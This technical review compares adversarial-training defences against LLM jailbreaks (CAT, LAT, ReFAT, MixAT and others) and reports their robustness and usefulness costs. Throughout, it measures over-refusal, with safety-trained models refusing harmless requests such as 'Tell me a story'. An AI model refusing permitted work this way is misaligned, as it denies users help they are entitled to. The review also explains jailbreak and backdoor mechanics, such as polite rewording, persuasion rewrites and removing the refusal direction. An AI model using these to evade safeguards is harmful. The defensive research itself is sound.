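Xhonneux and colleagues measured usefulness before and after training. The last two columns of the table count refusals in different ways. The Harmless set contains requests such as "Tell me a story" and "Explain how to bake a chocolate cake". The MMLU refusals are out of 5,700 questions, phrased as a user would ask them in a chat.

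| Model | Training | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered | MMLU questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 69.4 | 8.14 | 97.5% | 0 |
| | CAT | 67.3 | 7.39 | 65% | 20 |
| | CAPO | 67.2 | 7.53 | 90% | 2 |
| Gemma 2B | Original | 38.9 | 5.76 | 100% | 0 |
| | CAT | 38.3 | 4.64 | 100% | 5 |
| | CAPO | 37.5 | 4.58 | 100% | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 54.3 | 6.74 | 100% | 0 |
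| | CAT | 50.7 | 5.81 | 100% | 20 |
| Zephyr 7B | Original | 60.3 | 7.28 | 100% | 0 |
| | CAT | 56.7 | 5.51 | 99% | 217 |
| | R2D2 | 61.7 | 5.74 | 42.5% | 308 |
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 43.2 | 6.27 | 97.5% | – |
| | CAT | 43.0 | 6.04 | 95% | – |

The paper labels the trained Zephyr model as CAPO in its main results, but this appears to be a mistake, since its text and list of settings describe only a CAT version. The 99% in the same row can't be exact, because each of the 40 requests counts for 2.5%. R2D2 was trained from the base version of Mistral 7B, so Zephyr's original scores are not R2D2's starting point.

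CAT reduced MMLU scores by 0.2 to 3.6 points. The losses on MT-Bench's ten-point scale were proportionally larger, with Zephyr losing 1.77 points, nearly a quarter of its score. CAT also caused one large loss on a multiple-choice test, lowering Gemma's ARC-E score from 71.4 to 60.5.

For Gemma, the attacks seem to cause much of the drop in usefulness. Fine-tuning it with the IPO loss but without any attack raised ARC-E by 9.4 points and ARC-C by 10.7, whereas CAPO lowered them by 2.6 and 4.4. For Phi-3-mini, MMLU fell by 4.1 points without attacks and by 2.2 under CAPO, so this comparison shows no extra drop from the attacks. Fine-tuning on refusals can therefore reduce usefulness by itself, and it made neither model more robust unless the training included attacks.

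The two counts of refusals are often inconsistent, so a single test of over-refusal can miss most of the problem. Phi-3-mini with CAT refused more than a third of the Harmless requests but only 0.4% of the MMLU questions. Zephyr with CAT answered nearly all the Harmless requests but refused 3.8% of the MMLU questions, not far below R2D2's 5.4%.

Xhonneux and colleagues trace some of the refusals to the style of the training data. Harmful prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench are mostly commands that begin with phrases like "Tell me" or "Give instructions". In training, the correct response to these prompts is always a refusal, so if few of the harmless conversations begin the same way, the model can lower its loss by refusing commands instead of learning which requests are harmful. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but complied with "Could you please tell me a story?" Polite wording can also help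 harmful requests get through. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote the Harmless set with the same grammar as HarmBench to detect this shortcut.

### How the chat template affects the results

Chat software wraps each user message in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the message starts and ends and where the model's answer should begin. Developers teach models to refuse within this format, and researchers use it when they test jailbreaks. The usual software for running the MMLU and ARC benchmarks leaves out the template, so the model treats the question as text to continue and is much less likely to refuse.

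Refusals are even harder to detect with ARC, because the model never writes anything. The test software calculates the probability of each possible answer and picks the most probable one. A model that would refuse a question in a chat still gets it right if the correct option is the most probable.

Benchmark scores measured without the chat template can be misleading. R2D2 has the highest MMLU score of the three Zephyr and R2D2 models in the table, yet it answered fewer than half of the Harmless requests. Its robustness was measured with the template and its MMLU score without it, and Xhonneux and colleagues point out that no real system would switch the template on for harmful messages and off for harmless ones. MT-Bench does use the template, but its questions are worded differently from HarmBench's commands, so it can miss refusals that depend on the style of a request.

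*MixAT* reports benchmark scores for the same kinds of model with and without the template:

| Model | ARC-E without / with | ARC-C without / with | MMLU without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 81.0 / 74.8 | 55.2 / 50.9 | 56.2 / 55.6 |
| Zephyr 7B with CAT | 78.2 / 69.4 | 51.1 / 43.9 | 54.8 / 55.2 |
| R2D2 | 80.1 / 71.8 | 52.9 / 42.1 | 56.1 / 47.8 |

The template also lowers the original model's scores, so the effect of training is better measured by the gap between the original and trained models. With the template, the gap for CAT grows from 2.8 to 5.4 points on ARC-E and from 4.1 to 7.0 on ARC-C, but shrinks from 1.4 to 0.4 on MMLU. R2D2 is almost level with Zephyr on MMLU without the template, but 7.8 points behind with it. The standard set-up, without the template, therefore understates the damage from both methods, though not on every benchmark.

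### Later tests of over-refusal

*MixAT* also used XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests written to catch over-refusal. Many of them contain words that usually appear in dangerous requests. CAT roughly halved the share that each model answered:

| Model | XSTest, original | XSTest, CAT | Harmless, CAT | MT-Bench, original / CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 98.8% | 50.0% | 95.0% | 6.14 / 5.37 |
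| Llama 3 8B | 98.0% | 48.4% | 65.0% | 7.33 / 6.57 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.2% | 52.4% | 92.5% | 8.53 / 7.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98.8% | 42.0% | 92.5% | 8.54 / 7.24 |

The problem is no smaller in the larger models. It barely shows up on the Harmless set for three of the four models, probably because requests for stories and recipes are too obviously innocent to reveal it. The CAT version of Zephyr that Xhonneux and colleagues released scored 50.8% on XSTest, no better than the retrained one, and R2D2 scored 33.6%.

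Ordinary benchmarks can show little of the usefulness a model loses in training. After a shorter CAT run, Zephyr scored within half a point of the original model on ARC-E, ARC-C and MMLU, but it answered only 45.6% of XSTest prompts.

Further runs in *MixAT* suggest that the choice of harmful prompts causes much of this over-refusal. The short run used HarmBench's plain requests with embedding perturbations. When the training instead used only persuasive rewordings of those requests, Zephyr answered 93.6% of XSTest with perturbations and 94.0% without them, so the perturbations seem to cause little of the over-refusal here. Plain requests probably cause more because they look more like XSTest's questions than the elaborate rewordings do. But training without the plain requests left the model more likely to comply with them.

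Runs that mixed the two kinds of prompt gave erratic results. The model answered 86.4% of XSTest when rewordings were used in 80% of cases, but only 53.6% when they were used in 90%. Some of this variation is due to chance, since three runs of MixAT that differed only in their random seed scored 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8%. Differences of 10 or 20 points between single runs are therefore weak evidence, but the fall from 98.8% to about 50% under CAT is too large and too consistent across models to be noise.

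The Harmless set also gives unstable results. In *MixAT*, a CAT version of Llama 3 8B answered 65% of the set's requests. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, a released CAT version answered 85% and a newly trained one 100%. Across four base models, the CAT and CAPO models in that paper answered between 85% and 100%.

WARDEN's extra weight on difficult examples made models refuse harmless requests again in some cases. Two WARDEN versions of CAPO on Zephyr answered 55% and 47.5% of the Harmless requests, compared with 97.5% for ordinary CAPO, while MMLU fell by less than two points. One WARDEN version of CAT on Llama 3 8B answered 65%, down from 100%. Stronger adversarial training can evidently cause over-refusal even when the model's measured knowledge hardly changes.

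Other ways of teaching a model to refuse can cause more over-refusal than CAT. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports an over-refusal rate of 17.5% for Llama 2 7B with CAT, compared with 51.0% for a baseline called RT, presumably ordinary refusal training. A defence called circuit breakers had almost the same rate as CAT, 17.0%. The comparison doesn't include the original model, so it doesn't show how many of the refusals CAT added.

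### The win rate after CAT

Fu and Wang measured the quality of whole answers. They used AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate against text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, with Llama 3 70B as the judge. They also trained each model with both pairs of cut-offs:

| Model | Original | CAT, relaxed cut-offs (1.0 and −3.0) | CAT, original cut-offs (0.5 and −5.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 76.86% | 36.66% | 23.60% |
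| Mistral 7B | 90.96% | 15.76% | 12.12% |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.70% | 67.51% | 67.65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.99% | 45.71% | 52.46% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.14% | 77.07% | 71.11% |
| Gemma 2B | 63.96% | 41.75% | 38.91% |

These drops in usefulness are much larger than expected from the 2024 results. Even with the relaxed cut-offs, Mistral went from beating the reference model nine times out of ten to losing more than eight times out of ten. A win rate doesn't distinguish refusals from poor answers, since both count as losses, but users would notice either.

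The cut-offs explain only a small part of the damage. Relaxing them improved Vicuna by 13 points and Qwen by 6, and changed Mistral and Gemma by less than 4. Llama 2 hardly changed, and Llama 3.1 did better with the original cut-offs.

Xhonneux and colleagues had found a much milder effect on Mistral 7B, which lost 0.93 points on MT-Bench and still answered every Harmless request. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Fu and Wang used a later version of the model and trained it for 60 updates instead of 780. They trained the embedding layer and the query and key matrices of the attention layers, whereas Xhonneux and colleagues trained all the linear layers. Their attack may also have been stronger, if they did not scale the perturbation radius by embedding length. No experiment has separated these factors, so 15.76% is better read as the result of one configuration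 than as typical of CAT, although every model in the table lost at least 14 points.

Fu and Wang responded with ER-CAT, which adds a penalty on the embedding matrix and improved the win rate for some of the models.

### Proposals for reducing the cost

Xhonneux and colleagues acknowledge that their methods have many hyperparameters, which they lacked the computing power to tune thoroughly. They expected better settings alone to improve the balance between robustness and usefulness considerably. Later results only partly support this. The best cut-offs do differ from model to model, but Fu and Wang's looser ones recovered less than half of the lost win rate.

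The original paper is also an unreliable guide to tuning. Its main text links a larger perturbation radius to more robustness and less usefulness, as one would expect. Its appendix describes the opposite pattern for the same experiment, with the MMLU score rising from 0 to about 39% as the radius grows. Both the main text and the appendix report that smaller values of β increase robustness and reduce usefulness. But the appendix gives Phi-3-mini's β as 0.25 in one place and 0.5 in another, and lists Mistral's as "X", apparently a placeholder.

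They also suggested training on a larger and more varied set of harmful prompts, which would make it harder for a model to rely on grammar. The XSTest results for persuasive rewordings support the use of varied prompts, but they also show that the reworded prompts can't simply replace the plain ones. Adding harmless commands in the same style as HarmBench's would address the shortcut more directly, because the model could no longer tell the two sets apart by their wording.

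Xhonneux and colleagues also concede that the utility data may change a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. The utility loss trains the model to imitate UltraChat's answers, even where its own would have been just as good. They presented CAPO as a way round this. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, kept the harmless prompts but replaced the utility loss with a KL divergence:

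$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_u}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

This term is zero when the trained model responds to harmless prompts exactly as the original did, and it grows as the two diverge. The model learns to preserve its own behaviour instead of copying behaviour from another source. Hu and colleagues, who include two of CAT's original authors, adopted the change because it improved the balance between robustness and usefulness in preliminary experiments. They also removed the cut-offs, which made the models more robust. Fu and Wang, in contrast, made the cut-offs take effect earlier, but the KL term may provide some of the restraint that the cut-offs had.

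A developer can also adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness after training by multiplying one of CAT's added LoRA matrices by a constant, which strengthens or weakens the adapter's effect. In *MixAT*'s experiments on Zephyr, factors above 1 made the models more robust but caused substantial over-refusal. Factors between 0 and 1 reduced robustness somewhat but left the utility scores largely intact.

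## Perturbing hidden layers and adding real jailbreak prompts

CAT perturbs only the embeddings and starts every search from a plain harmful request. Related methods perturb a hidden layer instead, where the model has already partly processed the prompt, or start the search from a request reworded as a jailbreak. These methods change the attack used in training, whereas ER-CAT changes only the loss.

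### Latent adversarial training without a target

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs a model's hidden-layer activations, the vectors that one layer passes to the next. Researchers had used it on image classifiers before Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, applied it to language models of up to 7 billion parameters. Let f be the part of the network up to the perturbed layer and g the rest. Training then solves

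$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

If f is only the embedding lookup, this becomes adversarial training on embeddings. The attack is untargeted, meaning it raises the loss on the correct output y without steering the model toward any particular wrong output.

The method perturbs hidden layers because deeper layers represent concepts more abstractly than the input does. A long search over prompts could miss the one that triggers a bad behaviour, while a small shift in a hidden layer might trigger it directly. But the attack can also reach hidden states that no input produces. To limit this, Casper and colleagues clip each perturbed activation to the range observed in the current batch.

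The LAT experiment closest to CAT used DeBERTa-v3-large, a text classifier, to recognise descriptions of people being injured. The researchers planted eight "trojans" in the training data, each a mislabelled example repeated 250 times. They then fine-tuned the model on clean data while perturbing either the embeddings or, for LAT, the third of its 24 hidden layers. For each method, they plotted the best trade-offs between ordinary and robust performance. LAT improved the area under this curve by only 1.1% more than embedding perturbations did on adversarial texts written by people, and by 1.0% more on the trojans. In image classification, its advantage over pixel perturbations was 68% on unfamiliar attacks.

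Even the small gain on text may overstate LAT's benefit, because Casper and colleagues chose which layer to perturb by trying several. In some text-generation experiments, both LAT and embedding perturbations made Llama 2 7B respond more strongly to its planted trojans.

### Aiming the hidden-layer attack at a harmful answer

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attack a target. With h for the hidden activations, y for the refusal and ŷ for the harmful answer, the attack minimises

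$$-\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid h+\delta)-\log\big(1-p_\theta(y\mid h+\delta)\big)$$

It therefore makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely in a single search, whereas CAT's search only makes the harmful answer more likely. The model then trains on the same expression with the two answers swapped, plus a term for harmless conversations. The away term, which makes one of the two answers less likely, comes from R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues had been unable to make it work with CAT.

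For jailbreaks, the attack perturbs layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 jointly, and only at the prompt's token positions. Each layer has its own limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation. There is no standard limit. Sheshadri and colleagues chose theirs by trying a range of values, and found that results depended on the limit, the layers and the dataset.

They added LAT to refusal training that already included CAT-style embedding attacks. The table gives the attack success rates for Llama 3 8B, averaged over three training runs. A prefilling attack writes the opening words of the model's answer. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance, and is combined here with GCG.

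| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | Many-shot | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 16.5% | 63.8 |
| Refusal training | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 3.3% | 63.9 |
| With embedding attacks and LAT | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 61.3 |

The combined method clearly improves on refusal training, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from LAT and how much from the embedding attacks. The Llama 2 7B experiment does show what LAT adds, because it included a model trained with embedding attacks alone. Adding LAT gave the best average robustness, but training with embedding attacks had already reduced every attack's success rate to 4.3% or less, so LAT could lower the rates by only a few more percentage points.

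The choice of grader matters more than these differences. The table uses StrongREJECT, a grader designed to avoid counting failed jailbreaks as successes. With HarmBench's judge, PAIR's success rate on the original Llama 3 was 54.0%, six times the StrongREJECT figure.

With or without LAT, training took nine times as many passes through the model as refusal training. R2D2 took 6,558 times as many as refusal training. That is about 730 times as many passes as LAT, but R2D2 used only 36 times as many processor-hours as LAT.

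LAT had a much larger effect on backdoors, which are planted trigger phrases that make a model answer harmfully. Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned five backdoored models to prefer harmless answers, without showing them the triggers. A reward model then scored the models' answers to prompts containing the trigger. For one trigger, the average score was −8.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.7 after fine-tuning with LAT. The hidden-layer attack helped make up for the triggers missing from the training prompts, but the researchers didn't test whether embedding attacks would have done the same.

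Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, used LAT as a baseline for a method that adjusts a model's activations while it answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, LAT was about as safe as their method but considerably less useful. On three other models, LAT reached higher peak safety but reduced usefulness by an amount that users can't adjust after training. LAT also had about twice as much training data, so the comparison is only rough.

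### Removing the refusal direction

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) perturbs hidden activations without a gradient search. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, built it on an earlier finding that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in the activations. To estimate this direction at a given layer, they subtract the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, using the last token of the user's message. If r̂ is the resulting vector scaled to length 1, the attack removes the part of each activation that lies along it:

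$$h'=h-\hat r\,(\hat r^\top h)$$

For example, take h = (3, 1) and r̂ = (0.8, 0.6). The component along r̂ is 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3, so the attack subtracts (2.4, 1.8) and leaves (0.6, −0.8), which is at right angles to r̂. This removes this signal that the prompt is harmful and leaves the rest of h unchanged.

Yu and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that this imitates real jailbreaks. Four types of jailbreak, including GCG and PAIR, shifted the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they reset the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful prompts, the jailbreaks largely stopped working. The reset is the stronger evidence because it intervenes on the proposed cause. The researchers also found that the refusal direction from the last few layers did more damage than almost all of 99 random directions, and concluded that it approximates the worst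 possible perturbation. This is weak evidence, however, because most random directions have little to do with refusal. A comparison with directions found by PGD would have been more informative.

The model learns to refuse harmful requests while the researchers remove the refusal direction on a random share of them. The training uses no away loss. The researchers recompute the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, because it changes as the model learns.

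The table compares ReFAT with CAT and with refusal training that uses the same data but doesn't remove the refusal direction. The last attack removes this direction at test time, which requires access to the model's internals.

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Direction removed | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 97.2% |
| | Refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 96.4% |
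| | CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 96.6% |
| | LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 98.0% |
| | ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 97.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 63.5% | 69.7% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| | Refusal training | 57.5% | 43.4% | 70.0% | 88.4% |
| | CAT | 19.9% | 45.7% | 67.2% | 83.6% |
| | ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 21.1% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 7B | Original | 61.4% | 38.4% | 92.8% | 89.2% |
| | Refusal training | 54.7% | 29.5% | 44.2% | 88.4% |
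| | CAT | 14.9% | 14.8% | 64.4% | 87.9% |
| | ReFAT | 11.6% | 8.8% | 18.8% | 88.7% |

ReFAT's advantage in the fifth column is unsurprising, since it trains on that attack. The PAIR results are more informative, because ReFAT beats CAT on all three models without having trained on reworded prompts. The two perform similarly against GCG. The LAT row isn't a controlled comparison, because it describes a model that Sheshadri and colleagues had already released, with its own training data.

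The XSTest scores are far above the roughly 50% that CAT models reached in the *MixAT* experiments. Yu and colleagues added 150 XSTest prompts to the training data and tested on 100 others, which probably explains much of the difference. If so, training on a small number of harmless prompts that look dangerous can prevent much of the over-refusal.

ReFAT needs about 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per training example, compared with 11 of each for CAT. The ReFAT paper claims a 1,700-fold saving over R2D2 in total passes, but that ratio is correct only for forward passes. When backward passes are included, the paper's figures give a saving of about 1,030-fold over R2D2 and 9-fold over CAT.

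Some GCG prompts still succeeded against ReFAT. They often made the model answer in Italian or very casual English, which differed from the language of the harmless prompts used to estimate the refusal direction. Yu and colleagues suggest estimating the direction from more varied prompts.

### Many directions and no fixed harmful answer

CAT and targeted LAT steer the model towards one prepared harmful answer per prompt, and removing the refusal direction tends to produce plain compliance. Real jailbreaks can also elicit role-play, code or answers in another language. In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore search for a set of perturbations that change the model's behaviour in different ways.

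Their attack learns K = 64 directions v₁, …, v₆₄, each of length 1. It adds one of them, multiplied by a strength λ, to every token's activation at layer 10, and measures how much the activations change at layer 20. Averaging this change over a batch of harmful prompts gives a vector cₖ for each direction. The search maximises the nuclear norm of the matrix with these vectors as columns:

$$\max_{v_1,\dots,v_K}\;\big\|\,[c_1,\dots,c_K]\,\big\|_*$$

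The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values. It grows when the columns get longer and when their directions differ more. Two columns of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles. A column is long only if its direction moves the activations the same way for many prompts, so the search favours perturbations with consistent effects.

This objective does not refer to harm, but in a ten-step run the share of outputs counted as harmful rose from 17% to 67%, and the harmful outputs became more varied in meaning. The model then learns to refuse harmful prompts under all the perturbations. It also learns to match the original model's answers to harmless prompts under perturbation, whereas CAT leaves harmless prompts unperturbed.

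Chen and colleagues tested seven attacks and graded answers with StrongREJECT. Each robustness figure below is the average of their seven reported scores, and lower is better. Over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses on OR-Bench, a set of requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Measure | Original | Targeted LAT | ReFAT | Target-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Jailbreak score | 29.4 | 10.2 | 8.9 | 4.1 |
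| | Over-refusal | 5.6% | 21.5% | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Jailbreak score | 15.7 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| | Over-refusal | 10.0% | 38.4% | 29.9% | 19.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Jailbreak score | 50.8 | 12.7 | 12.1 | 5.3 |
| | Over-refusal | 1.2% | 4.7% | 3.6% | 4.2% |

Much of the gain comes from better defence against CodeChameleon, an attack that hides the request in a coding task. On Llama 3, this accounts for about two thirds of the advantage over targeted LAT. The earlier methods barely reduced CodeChameleon's score, which supports the argument that their training attacks were too narrow. The study did not test CAT or MixAT. Its training data also included 1,000 harmless OR-Bench prompts, so the over-refusal test resembled what the model had trained on.

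The paper divides 20 passes among 64 directions to get 0.31 passes per perturbation, compared with 20 for targeted LAT. But each pass processes 64 perturbed copies at once, so it needs about 64 times as much memory for activations. In the paper's timings, finding all 64 perturbations takes about 0.77 seconds, close to the 0.85 seconds targeted LAT takes to find one. The method therefore finds more perturbations in about the same time, provided the processor has enough memory.

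### Smaller updates and attacks on a pruned model

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, tried to make LAT itself cheaper. Their method, LAT-ReFT, freezes the model and trains only a small correction to the activations at one layer:

$$\Phi(h)=h+R^\top(Wh+b-Rh)$$

The few rows of the matrix R pick out a small subspace of the activations. The correction replaces the part of h in that subspace, Rh, with a learned value, Wh + b, and leaves the rest of h unchanged. The number of parameters trained is between 0.0066% and 0.0203% of the number in the full model.

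To reduce the compute the attack needs, He and colleagues run PGD on a pruned copy of the model and apply the resulting perturbation to the full one. The copy lacks 25% of the neurons in the feed-forward blocks, which contain about two thirds of a transformer's parameters. They score each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, and remove those with the lowest scores.

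They tested LAT-ReFT only on classifiers, in tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. The attacks added a suffix to make the classifier choose the wrong label. The table shows GCG's success rate and the computation per training step for the film review task.

| Model | LAT | CAT | LAT-ReFT | Computation saved compared with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 8% | 15% | 16% |
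| Qwen2.5 3B | 10% | 35% | 26% | 41% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 14% | 19% | 33% | 32% |

LAT-ReFT was less robust than LAT on every model. On Qwen, suffixes of random tokens succeeded 38% of the time against LAT-ReFT and 6% against LAT. The 57% to 74% reduction in peak memory is more impressive than the reduction in computation.

In ablations on Pythia, correcting only the last token left GCG with a 61% success rate, while correcting the last 20 tokens lowered it to 26%, because attention carries the perturbation from uncorrected tokens to the final one. Using the pruned copy then raised the rate to 33%. Removing half of the neurons raised it to 89%, and removing a random 25% raised it to 95%, so the low-compute attack works only with light and careful pruning. These findings have not been tested on a chat model, which can produce many different harmful answers.

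### Perturbing reworded requests

MixAT leaves the perturbation in the embeddings and changes the prompt. A language model first rewords the harmful request with one of 40 persuasion strategies, such as an appeal to authority, from an existing attack called PAP. The usual PGD search then perturbs the embeddings of the reworded request:

$$\hat x=E(x')+\delta,\qquad x'\in R(x),\quad\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

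Here R(x) is the set of rewordings of x. By default, half of the training batches use rewordings and half use plain requests, with perturbations added to both. Rewording moves the prompt much further than ε allows, and the search then covers the neighbourhood of the new prompt.

The main measure in *MixAT* is the at-least-one attack success rate (ALO-ASR). A harmful request counts as broken if asking it directly or using any of six attacks produces a harmful answer. This represents an attacker who tries all of these methods, and it reveals weaknesses that are hard to see in the separate rates for each attack. The ALO-ASR also rises as attacks are added, so values from studies that use different attacks aren't comparable.

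| Model | Original | CAT | LAT | Rewordings only | MixAT | MixAT with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100% | 67.5% | 97.5% | 77.5% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 82.5% | 67.5% | 70.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 92.5% | 75.0% | 85.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 82.5% | – | 100% | 7.5% | – |

The models in the CAT and LAT columns were retrained for the study. CAT stopped nearly all direct requests but remained weak against rewording. PAIR succeeded on 70% of requests to the Llama model and 72.5% of those to the 14B Qwen model. MixAT reduced both rates to below 10%, although its training used PAP's rewordings, not PAIR's.

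LAT was hard to tune. A version for Zephyr that preserved the original model's behaviour offered almost no protection. Another version had an ALO-ASR of 52.5%, but its MMLU score fell to 22.9, below random guessing. The Llama 3 model released by Sheshadri and colleagues had an ALO-ASR of 40.0%, much better than the model retrained with the public code. The 40.0% result contradicts the paper's summary, which puts earlier defences above 50%. The summary also puts MixAT below 20%, but its figure for Llama 3 is 25%.

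These results come from only 40 requests, and the attacks are random. In three runs against the same CAT model, PAIR succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0% of requests, and the ALO-ASR ranged from 40% to 70%. Differences between moderately robust models can therefore be due to chance alone. The gap between CAT and MixAT is better supported. On 240 requests, without GCG or human-written jailbreaks, the ALO-ASR was 56.2% for CAT and 6.7% for MixAT.

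Most of the models were trained and tested with 4-bit weights, and this compression also affected the results. Without it, the ALO-ASR on Zephyr was 90% for CAT and 22.5% for MixAT.

MixAT's robustness came with a loss of usefulness on some models. Llama 3 answered 40.0% of XSTest with MixAT and 48.4% with CAT, and it scored 5.6 on MT-Bench with MixAT and 6.6 with CAT. The 14B Qwen model showed the same pattern. On Zephyr, MixAT answered more of XSTest than CAT and scored about the same on MT-Bench.

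Training Zephyr with MixAT took four hours on two A100s and cost about $11, compared with $20 for CAT. MixAT cost less because it ran for 300 training steps instead of 760. Each step took about 48 seconds with MixAT and 32 with CAT, so MixAT would take about 50% longer for the same number of steps. Replacing a tenth of the training prompts with GCG attacks made training take nearly eight times as long.

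### Which changes have controlled evidence behind them

The combination of rewordings and perturbations has the clearest support. The *MixAT* experiments trained Zephyr for the same number of steps with each ingredient alone and with both:

| Training prompts | Embeddings perturbed | GCG | PAIR | ALO-ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Yes | 12.5% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Reworded | No | 55.0% | 15.0% | 77.5% |
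| Reworded | Yes | 2.5% | 0.0% | 12.5% |

Training with only perturbations or only rewordings leaves about three quarters of the requests open to at least one attack. Alternating between perturbed plain requests and unperturbed rewordings also helps, but less than MixAT, which had the lower ALO-ASR at eight of nine mixing ratios. Perturbing the rewordings therefore adds protection beyond that gained from training on both kinds of attack separately.

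*MixAT* also provides good evidence for repeating the attack as the model changes. Generating every training attack against the original model instead raised the ALO-ASR from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3. ReFAT's similarly well-controlled comparison with refusal training on the same data shows that removing the refusal direction improves robustness to text attacks on all three models.

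The evidence on harmful targets is less clear. Sheshadri and colleagues found that untargeted LAT did much worse than targeted LAT against prefilling and GCG, and similarly or slightly worse against most other attacks. Chen and colleagues did better without a target. In their ablation on Qwen, 64 very different directions worked as well as 512, and both sets beat one targeted direction. They conclude that variety matters more than the number of directions. But they changed the target and the number of directions together and did not test 64 similar directions, so the ablation supports their method as a whole more than this explanation of it.

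The case for perturbing hidden layers instead of embeddings is even weaker. In He and colleagues' tests on classifiers, LAT resisted GCG better than CAT on all three models, but LAT updated every parameter while CAT updated less than 1%. In Yu and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, LAT did better against GCG and CAT did better against PAIR, but the two methods used different training data. The closest comparisons are on DeBERTa, where LAT's advantage was about 1%, and on Llama 2, where training on embedding attacks had left little room for improvement. Perturbing hidden layers may help with other problems, such as backdoors, but no experiment has shown that the choice of layer alone gives a large benefit against jailbreaks.

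## Does robustness to embedding attacks carry over to text attacks?

Training on shifted embeddings makes models harder to jailbreak with text, but the gain depends on the attack. In the 2024 experiments, the gain was large against attacks that leave the wording of the harmful request intact. Against PAIR, which rewrites the request, it ranged from nearly complete protection to none.

### The 2024 tests

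Xhonneux and colleagues trained five chat models: Gemma 2B, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral, Zephyr and Llama 2. They count these as five families, although Zephyr is a fine-tuned Mistral. They updated only the small LoRA matrices added to the linear layers.

They then attacked the models using the first 40 requests in HarmBench's test set. Besides GCG and PAIR, they used three other attacks:

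- AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to evolve a readable jailbreak text that goes around the request.
- The in-context attack shows the model 64 examples of compliance and then asks the harmful question.
- The adaptive attack combines a hand-written prompt template with a random search for a suffix.

HarmBench's judge graded the answers to GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. The researchers graded the answers to the in-context attack by hand, because some outputs were so unlike human text that the judge could not grade them reliably.

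| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | In-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 42% |
| | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 85% |
| | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 0% |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 0% |
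| Zephyr 7B | Original | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| | R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GCG's success rate fell on every model, although the training had used no suffixes. The in-context attack succeeded at least 85% of the time on three of the original models but failed every time on all the CAT versions. Some of those failures may not be refusals, since an attack also fails if the model writes nonsense.

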